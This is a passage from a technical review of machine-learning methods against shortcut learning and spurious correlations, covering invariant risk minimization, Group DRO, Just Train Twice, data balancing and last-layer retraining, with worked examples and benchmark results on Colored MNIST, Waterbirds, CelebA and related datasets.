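The derivative shows whether scaling every score slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment k. If it is zero in every environment, changing the multiplier would not reduce the loss in any of them.

The derivative for the pooled score 2.197(c + s) is −0.024 in environment 1, where the score is underconfident, and +0.024 in environment 2, where it is overconfident. The derivative for 2.197c, which uses only the core feature, is zero in both. But the squared derivatives for the pooled score add up to only 0.0012, while its loss, summed over the environments, is 0.358, compared with 0.650 for 2.197c. The penalty weight λ therefore has to exceed about 250 before 2.197c has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled score.

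### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a dataset they built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%, so that even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Color each image red or green according to its label, but use the wrong color in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

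Color is therefore a better guide than the digit in both training environments and a very bad one in the test environment. The accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network that never saw the colors. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the best minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, but chose the settings for standard training arbitrarily.

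Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and a squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than standard training. But selecting an IRMv1 network by its training objective would have yielded one that did worse on the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

### How many environments does IRM need?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for data that mix stable and spurious variables linearly. If the same classifier is best for a linear representation of rank r in roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions, then that classifier is best for the representation in every environment. For images, d is the number of pixel values, so the theorem may require thousands of environments, although two were enough in their experiment. They left the nonlinear case open.

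Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give sharper conditions for classification. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with a fixed probability. The core features follow a normal distribution with mean y × μ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment. The d_s spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean y × μₖ and variance σₖ², where μₖ and σₖ² depend on the environment k. The input x is a function of both sets of features, and both can be recovered from x. They also assume unlimited data from each of the E training environments.

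If x is a linear function of the features, the result depends on whether E is larger than d_s:

- If E > d_s, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint, with a nonzero classifier, uses only the core features.
- If E ≤ d_s and the means μₖ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the best classifier based on the core features alone. IRM therefore prefers a solution that relies on the shortcut.

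A small example shows how the second result arises. Suppose the background has two spurious features, color and texture, each with a variance of one. In environment 1 their means are 3y and y, where y is the label, and in environment 2 they are y and 3y. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has a mean of 4y and a variance of two in both environments, so its best weight is the same in both. The sum looks invariant even though it comes entirely from the background. A third environment in which both means are y would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean would fall to 2y.

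Colored MNIST is an easy case by this count because it has two training environments and a single spurious feature. Photographs of natural scenes probably contain many more spurious features than there are environments available for training.

In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a network can nearly satisfy the penalty without having learned the invariant rule. They construct a predictor that uses only the core features on inputs close to the typical training examples and all the features elsewhere. On the training data, it matches the ideal predictor except on a share of examples that shrinks exponentially as d_s grows, and its penalty is even smaller. In a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, it makes the same predictions as a model from standard training on almost every example. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly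 enough, and the weights from standard training worked reasonably well in every training environment, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term.

This construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them.

### What the practical penalty accepts

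Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which adding environments does not fix. They studied data with two binary features, like c and s, where c is equally reliable in every environment and the reliability of s varies. The original two-level version of IRM identifies c from any two different environments, but the scalar version can still accept a predictor that uses s.

The numerical example shows why, if the squared loss ½(score − y)² replaces the logistic loss. Let p be the share of examples in which s is right, and let m = 2p − 1. For a score ac + bs, the derivative in the penalty is

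a² + b² + 1.6abm − 0.8a − bm.

Setting a = 0.625 makes the two terms with m cancel, because 1.6 × 0.625 = 1. Setting b = 0.331 then makes the remaining terms add up to zero. The score 0.625c + 0.331s therefore has no penalty in any environment, however reliable s is. The penalty measures only whether making the whole score larger or smaller would help, so it doesn't detect that moving weight from one feature to the other would help.

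The best score based on c alone is 0.8c, which has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. The mixed score has an average loss of 0.118 over the two training environments, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective however large λ is. If s is later right only 10% of the time, the mixed score has the wrong confidence in its predictions, and its loss rises to 0.38. Its accuracy remains 90% because it still follows c whenever the features disagree.

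In Kamath and colleagues' main example, the shortcut s is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where s is right 10% of the time, the loss is 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the scalar version of IRM, so IRM's penalty made the model more dependent on s. Adding any number of training environments in which s is right more than 72% of the time leaves the solution unchanged.

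The failure depends on the loss and on how often c and s are right. With the logistic loss, 2.197c is the only nonzero score of the form ac + bs that has zero penalty in both environments of the numerical example, so a very large λ gives the right answer there. But Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for the logistic loss when c is right 95% of the time and s is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the proportions from their main example, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training.

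Risk extrapolation (REx), a method related to IRM, instead penalizes differences between the environments' losses. It would penalize the mixed score, whose losses are 0.101 and 0.134, but it could also penalize a correct rule if one environment had noisier labels.

Limited data cause another problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the scalar version finds the invariant rule and changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point to imitate random sampling. Requiring the penalty to be exactly zero then led to a model that always outputs zero. So λ must be large enough to rule out the shortcut, but not so large that sampling noise leaves only the zero model. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

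### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested how much such choices matter. Both had also worked on the original IRM paper. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compares nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each divided into several environments, or domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each algorithm trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the one left out.

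Every algorithm got the same networks, the same data augmentation and 20 random choices of settings for each test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They compared three ways of choosing the settings:

| Data for choosing settings | Standard training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Standard training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
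|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat standard training by more than one point on average, regardless of how the settings were chosen. Group DRO, with domains as its groups, did not beat standard training either. IRM had a clear advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when examples from the test domain were used to choose the settings. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average in the last row would be 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for standard training.

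Held-out examples from the training domains also contain the shortcut, so choosing settings by accuracy on them favors models that use it. Choosing settings by accuracy on examples from the test domain can avoid this, but anyone who has those examples could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider results selected on the test domain invalid for benchmarking and report them only to show how much room for improvement remains.

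The 2023 paper *ERM++* later reported that further tuning let standard training, the baseline, outperform all recent methods on DomainBed.

### Replies in defence of IRM

DomainBed may be a poor test of what IRM is designed to do. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled as a dog.

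Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, show that IRM's advantage over standard training depends on how the data are generated. If only the mix of inputs changes between environments, and the relation between the full input and the label stays the same, both methods reach the same solution with unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to approach it. If the label influences the spurious feature, or a hidden factor influences both, standard training can keep using that feature even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, they prove that a version of IRM gets close to the intended rule with a finite sample.

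The experiments agreed with the theory. IRM did much better than standard training on the original Colored MNIST and on two variants with hidden common causes, but neither method was clearly better on a variant where only the selection of images created the correlation. However, the proof assumes many environments, with the number growing like nᵖ for polynomials of degree p in n input dimensions.

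By the same reasoning, IRM should have little advantage on a dataset like Waterbirds. The bird fully determines the label, so the relation between the full image and the label is the same in every environment. The penalty also stops working once a network classifies all its training examples correctly and with high confidence. The loss and its derivative are then close to zero, even if the network still relies on the shortcut. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a later version of IRM designed for labels that the core features fully determine. This version also limits how much information the features can carry.

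Other defenders of IRM blame the way researchers train and evaluate it. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, noticed that most implementations copied the original practice of computing each update from all 50,000 training images of Colored MNIST. Small batches give noisier updates, which can help training escape poor solutions. With small batches, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.3% for IRMv1 and from 67.0% to 68.4% on average across seven versions of IRM. The differences between versions also nearly disappeared, so some of the apparent progress since 2019 may have come from how well each version worked with large batches.

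Zhang and colleagues also object to testing on a single environment, because a model can do well there without being invariant. They average accuracy over many environments instead. These changes improve the experiments, but a gain of just over one point on Colored MNIST is not enough to refute the DomainBed result.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that IRM helps when the spurious feature is simple and its correlation with the label clearly changes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares IRM with standard training on text classification under increasing label noise. As the noise made the core features less reliable, models trained the standard way shifted to the shortcut and failed badly when the correlation was reversed, while IRM models were largely unaffected.

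The advantage can be small, though. On a version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM reached 72.0% in the test environment with 500 training examples, and standard training reached 69.0%. With 2,000 examples, they reached 91.0% and 90.0%. The paper attributes the difference between benchmarks to the kind of change involved. The spurious signals in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds are simple and change strongly, whereas the changes in DomainBed are subtle and affect many features at once.

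Even if IRM works as intended, the spurious feature's relationship to the label has to differ between environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, notes that the feature looks invariant too if this relationship stays the same. In the numerical example, if s were right 95% of the time in both environments, its best weight would be 2.944 in both, and IRM would keep it. The same problem arises when the environments are made by splitting one dataset at random.

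Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods like IRM still do not consistently beat standard training because their guarantees assume many, diverse environments. With only a few environments, researchers cannot check whether this assumption holds. Many datasets do not record environments, so some methods for graph data infer them by clustering. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that these clusters may not match the real environments.

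Insisting on invariance can also discard useful features. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a case with two training environments and one test environment. A classifier that uses only the direct causes of the label has a 20% error rate in all three. One that uses an effect of the label has error rates of 3%, 5% and 4%, but an exact test for invariance would reject it because the feature's relation to the label changes slightly between environments. A third classifier, which uses the causes together with an unstable feature, has error rates of 1% and 4% in training and 49% in the test environment. Training data alone are not enough to tell which of the two non-invariant classifiers is safe; this requires knowing which parts of the data-generating process will stay the same.

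## Does training for the worst-performing group prevent shortcuts?

IRM needs data from several environments, while group DRO needs a group label for each training example, so somebody has to identify the spurious feature and label it throughout the training set. With these labels, training can directly optimize performance on the worst group.

### The objective and the algorithm

In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, Group DRO solves

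minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for all the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. The size of a group no longer matters. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land determine the objective whenever their average loss is the highest.

An earlier algorithm concentrated on whichever group currently had the highest loss, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g instead, with all the weights adding up to one, and let the weights change gradually. Each training step works as follows:

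1. Pick a group g at random, pick an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
3. Change θ in the direction that reduces ℓ, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight exponentially, so they have more influence on the parameters. Each epoch takes less than 5% longer than in standard training.

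In the numerical example, the standard model, 2.197c + 2.944s, has an average loss of 0.044 in the two groups where s matches y and 1.536 in the two where s contradicts y. With η = 0.1 and the model held fixed, ten typical draws from each group would raise the contradicting groups' share of the group weight from 50% to about 82%. Model updates would then reduce the coefficient on s.

Group DRO's updates stop when the weight on s is zero. The higher of the two losses is always at least their average, which is the loss on group-balanced data. The lowest average that any score of the form ac + bs can reach is 0.325, and only 2.197c reaches it. Since 2.197c has a loss of 0.325 in every group, it also minimizes the highest loss. Group DRO therefore arrives at the same score as DFR.

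Giving every group the same fixed weight would also work here, because without s all the groups are equally hard, but in general groups differ in difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the Group DRO solution, but finding those weights means solving the Group DRO problem. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. In a constructed case with two data points, the Group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to 1.0. On MultiNLI, sampling all groups equally often also did worse than Group DRO, with 64.8% worst-group accuracy compared with 77.7%. Standard training reached 66.4%.

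### Why large networks need regularization

A ResNet-50 can fit every image in the Waterbirds training set. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, which makes it nearly optimal for both the average loss and the highest group loss. The two objectives differ only if the network can't fit everything. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tested two ways of holding it back: a much stronger L2 penalty and stopping training early. The worst-group accuracies on test data were:

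| | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

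The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It did not help the text model on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a network given standard training with this penalty classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, because it kept the shortcut and could no longer memorize the images that didn't fit it. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 97.5%.

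Sagawa and colleagues conclude that without strong regularization, Group DRO does no better than standard training. This holds on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds, Group DRO beat standard training by 17 points with the usual settings. Two networks can fit the training data perfectly and still learn different rules, so the order in which a network fits the groups may also matter.

Even with regularization, the Waterbirds model overfit its smallest group. Its accuracy on that group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with one point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting to tune. This raises the loss more for smaller groups, so training fits them more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell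 by about three points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced, needs no group labels for the training set. It uses a first model's mistakes to find the examples that contradict the shortcut:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies.
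3. Train a second network on the training set with each of these examples repeated k times.

Training of the first network has to stop early, or the network memorizes the exceptions and makes no mistakes. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and shorter or longer training gave worse results. The method also depends on the network learning the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues warn that this may not happen when the dataset is small or the spurious feature is about as complex as the core one.

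JTT works well on the numerical example. The standard model is wrong exactly when s contradicts y, which happens in 5% of cases. Repeating these examples 19 times balances the groups and gives the model 2.197c. Repeating them k times, for any k from 3 to 170, makes the model follow c whenever c and s disagree.

In real data, the misclassified set is more mixed. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference, so JTT seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups rather than by finding especially informative examples.

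| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, but these results rely on a validation set with group labels to choose settings such as k and the number of epochs. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below standard training. Choosing by average accuracy brings the shortcut back because following the shortcut raises that average. In the numerical example, the model follows s when k is 1 or 2 and is right 95% of the time on ordinary validation data, compared with 90% for larger values of k.

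A small number of labels can be enough for tuning. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

Liu and colleagues also compared JTT with a method that minimizes the average loss on the worst-fitted share of examples and updates that share throughout training. That method reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. The examples it selected kept changing and often included many from other groups. JTT also got worse when they updated its list of mistakes every ten epochs.

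### Balancing the data

Group DRO and JTT both give rare groups more influence, but simpler methods can do this too. Subsampling discards examples until all groups, or all classes, are as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group or class equally often. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these simpler methods with Group DRO and JTT. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

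| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
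| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group subsampling had the highest score on Waterbirds although it used only 224 of the 4,795 images. Group DRO's lead in the last column comes entirely from MultiNLI; without that dataset, it would average 81.3% and group subsampling 82.2%. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI examples contain a negation word, so the shortcut is of limited use, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that fully balancing the groups does more harm by discarding data than it does good. Group DRO can adjust each group's weight according to its loss.

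Standard training also did far better here than in the other studies, scoring 79.7% on CelebA compared with 47.2% in the JTT paper. The wide search for settings may explain much of this improvement, which leaves JTT with almost no advantage. Without group labels for that search, every method lost 10 to 24 points on average. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

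Another advantage of subsampling over reweighting is that it relies less on regularization. Without early stopping and strong weight decay, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, group reweighting 12 and Group DRO 10.3. Theory for linear classifiers suggests why. Unregularized training can tend towards the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Giving those examples more weight doesn't move the boundary, but deleting some of them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing by deletion can lower the worst group's error for such classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

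### Shifts within groups

All these methods depend on the groups matching the shortcut. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example where the groups don't match it. There are two groups, and the shortcut s is +1 half the time in each. In the first group, the label y is always +1 when s is +1, and is random when s is −1. In the second, y is always −1 when s is −1, and is random when s is +1. s matches y 75% of the time in both groups, and therefore in any weighted mixture of them, so Group DRO can't remove the correlation. Zhou, Ma and colleagues weight examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. On tasks with faces, sentence pairs and toxic comments, this gave better worst-group accuracy than Group DRO when the groups were imperfect.

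*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also weights individual examples, and needs group labels only for the validation set. It gives the most weight to images that contradict the shortcut, but also to some majority images whose backgrounds look like a mix of land and water. The method performs as well as or better than several methods that use group labels for the whole training set.

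Even correct groups can be misleading if the training examples don't represent them well. The 56 waterbirds on land can't cover every species and pose. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends Group DRO to account for this. Before each update, the method moves each example's last-layer features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the higher loss to update the group weights and the network. The maximum distance is ε/√n_g, where ε is tuned and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

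The experiments tested this by changing the images in the smallest group between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. On a version of Colored MNIST, the minority digits were upright in training and rotated by 90° in the test.

| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues |
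|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Colored MNIST, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Colored MNIST, shifted | 65.9% | 71.8% |

On CelebA, Group DRO's score fell by almost 30 points when the people pictured wore glasses, and the new method's fell by 18. A high score on the original test is therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles members of the group who look different from those in training. On Waterbirds, however, both methods did better on the shifted test than on the original, which Jo and colleagues attribute to three landbird species that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. With corrected labels, Group DRO reached 94.1% and their method 95.1%, so differences of a few points on the usual Waterbirds test may partly reflect wrong labels.

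### Inferred environments

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from invariant and group-robust training. It first trains a network whose classifier compares an image's features with the average features of each class. An image's margin is its similarity to its own class minus its similarity to the other class. Images that contradict the shortcut tend to have low margins, so splitting the training set at the median margin gives two environments in which the shortcut differs in strength. The network then trains on both environments with the IRMv1 penalty and the REx penalty on differences in loss between them. Finally, *ProME* refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

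They report 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, the highest average among the methods they list with the same access to group labels. (They took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the conditions differ.) Their own comparisons suggest that the environments contribute little to this. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for four versions of the first stage:

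| | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the network itself | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Margins from a separate, fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The penalties added about six points before the refit and nothing after it. The source of the refit data mattered much more. Refitting on balanced training data instead of validation data lowered the Waterbirds score from 92.5% to 73.8%.

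Wang and colleagues also list results for XRM, an earlier method that infers groups without any group labels, even for tuning. When followed by Group DRO, XRM reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. This is the best evidence here that robust training can work without any group labels.

### Does full retraining change the features?

Full retraining can, in principle, make a network learn a core feature that its feature extractor lacks. A learned shortcut weakens the gradient for the core feature, and balancing the groups from the start of training prevents this. Balancing requires enough examples that contradict the shortcut for the network to learn from.

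On the usual benchmarks, there is little sign that training for the worst-performing group prevents shortcuts. Izmailov and colleagues found that Group DRO mostly improves the weighting in the last layer, and the ProME comparisons support this. Robust training also does little for some other problems. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied classifiers that output a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at a stated rate. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap for every training method, without changing the model.

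The ImageNet experiment described earlier is the clearest case of changed features. Training from scratch on stylized images raised shape bias far more than a new last layer did. That change came from replacing the training data rather than from a group-robust objective.

Training the whole network can also make its features worse. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyze a two-layer linear network in which the core and spurious features both predict the label with some noise. If the noise variances are σ_c² and σ_s², the combination with the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of

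σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

When the core feature has four times the noise variance of the spurious one, its share is only 20%. If the network has merged the two into a single feature in these proportions, a new last layer can't amplify the core part without also amplifying the spurious part. Ye and colleagues prove that refitting works nearly perfectly when the core feature is much less noisy than the spurious one, and can fail badly when it is much noisier. Waterbirds is an easy case because only the background is noisy.

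Their experiments with a pretrained network on the Dominoes images were consistent with this. When the core feature was the noisier one, refitting on the features left by standard training gave lower accuracy than refitting on the pretrained features. As a remedy, they extract the pretrained network's main features without using labels, freeze them, and train only the rest. When the noise was large, this improved accuracy after the refit by up to 4.5 points over standard training, IRM, JTT and a related robust method on two spurious-correlation datasets. So how a network is trained can affect the features available to a later correction, although the gain here came from protecting existing features rather than learning new ones.

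A network may not need full retraining even if refitting its last layer fails. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers often contain features that are more useful under changed conditions than those in the last layer. Classifiers fitted to these earlier layers without any data from the new conditions often did about as well as last-layer retraining with such data.

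## Which approach performs best on the benchmarks?

On the four standard benchmarks, the best post-hoc correction and the best full retraining score almost the same. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this in 2022, when they compared DFR with the leading methods of the time. Their comparison includes spread spurious attribute (SSA), which uses the group labels of the validation set to infer group labels for the training set. The worst-group accuracies were:

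| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Group labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% | None |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | Validation set, for tuning |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – | Training set, and validation set for tuning |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | Training set, and validation set for tuning |
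| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% | Validation set, for training and tuning |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | Validation set, for training and tuning |

Group DRO averages 82.0% over the four datasets and DFR 81.5%. Without MultiNLI, DFR would be slightly ahead.

DFR needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO. On CelebA, DFR needs them for 19,867 validation images, while Group DRO also needs them for 162,770 training images. But DFR trains its last layer on the group-labelled validation data, while JTT and Group DRO use that data only to choose settings, so part of DFR's lead over JTT may come from this extra data. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should train on them. SSA is the fairest comparison, because it has the same labels as DFR and also trains on them. SSA averages 81.3%, and SSA and DFR each win on two datasets.

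However, the scores come from several experiments. The JTT and Group DRO scores match those in the JTT paper, and the subsampling scores match those reported by Idrissi and colleagues. Tuning also differed, and the results of Idrissi and colleagues suggest how much tuning alone can raise the scores of standard training. Copying scores from earlier papers remains common. For instance, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes its baseline results from the original papers whenever available.

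### SubpopBench

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran all the methods themselves. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models.

In their main comparison, no method had any group labels, even for tuning. Methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. CRT (classifier retraining) refits the last layer on class-balanced training data. The average worst-group accuracies were:

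| | All 12 datasets | Without Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 59.1% |
| Group DRO, by class | 64.5% | 63.7% |
| CRT | 66.1% | 65.1% |
| DFR, by class | 66.2% | 64.2% |

The three methods with the highest averages all refit the last layer. DFR narrowly ranked first only because of Waterbirds, where it beat CRT by almost 13 points. That margin is probably another effect of the balanced Waterbirds validation set.

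DFR's gain over standard training also comes from a few datasets. It gained 11 to 34 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and two chest X-ray datasets. On the other eight datasets, it was slightly worse than standard training on average.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for the feature extractor and for the last layer separately. They sorted the datasets by the main way in which the test data differed from the training data. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with standard training:

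| Main difference | Balanced last layer | Balanced feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some classes rare in training | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some attribute values rare in training | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some attribute values absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations, the whole benefit came from the last layer, consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that Group DRO mostly improves the weighting of features. Better features helped a little when an attribute was rare. Yang and colleagues place MultiNLI in that category, which may explain why Group DRO outperforms DFR on it. Nothing helped with attributes that were absent from the training data. Similarly, no method clearly beat standard training on DomainBed.

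Correcting a spurious correlation may not even require a new last layer. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) observes that standard training fits each group's scores to how common the label is in that group. In the numerical example, this fitting adds the term 2.944s to the score, and subtracting it after training leaves 2.197c. The paper tests this idea on X-rays in which a chest drain, a treatment for a collapsed lung, reveals the diagnosis. When the drain was misleading, a standard network ranked a healthy patient above a sick one 77% of the time. Adjusting the scores of such networks after training improved them substantially, and on one of the two datasets it beat every other method. The adjustment requires knowing which images contain the spurious feature.

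Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose settings without group labels. Compared with the best possible choice, choosing by the accuracy of the worst class lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15 points. Choosing by worst-class accuracy works when the shortcut hurts one class more than the other, as it does for blond people in CelebA. It would fail in the numerical example, where the shortcut gives 95% accuracy in both classes and the core feature only 90%.

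Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. A diagnostic model could therefore have high accuracy on every group and still raise many false alarms.

### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that method rankings on different datasets often conflict. In the published SubpopBench results, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, which contains 60 kinds of object in various surroundings. Scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

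They suspected that some datasets do not really measure resistance to shortcuts. To check this, they defined a statistic K for how much harder the spurious correlation makes a task:

K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, standard model)]

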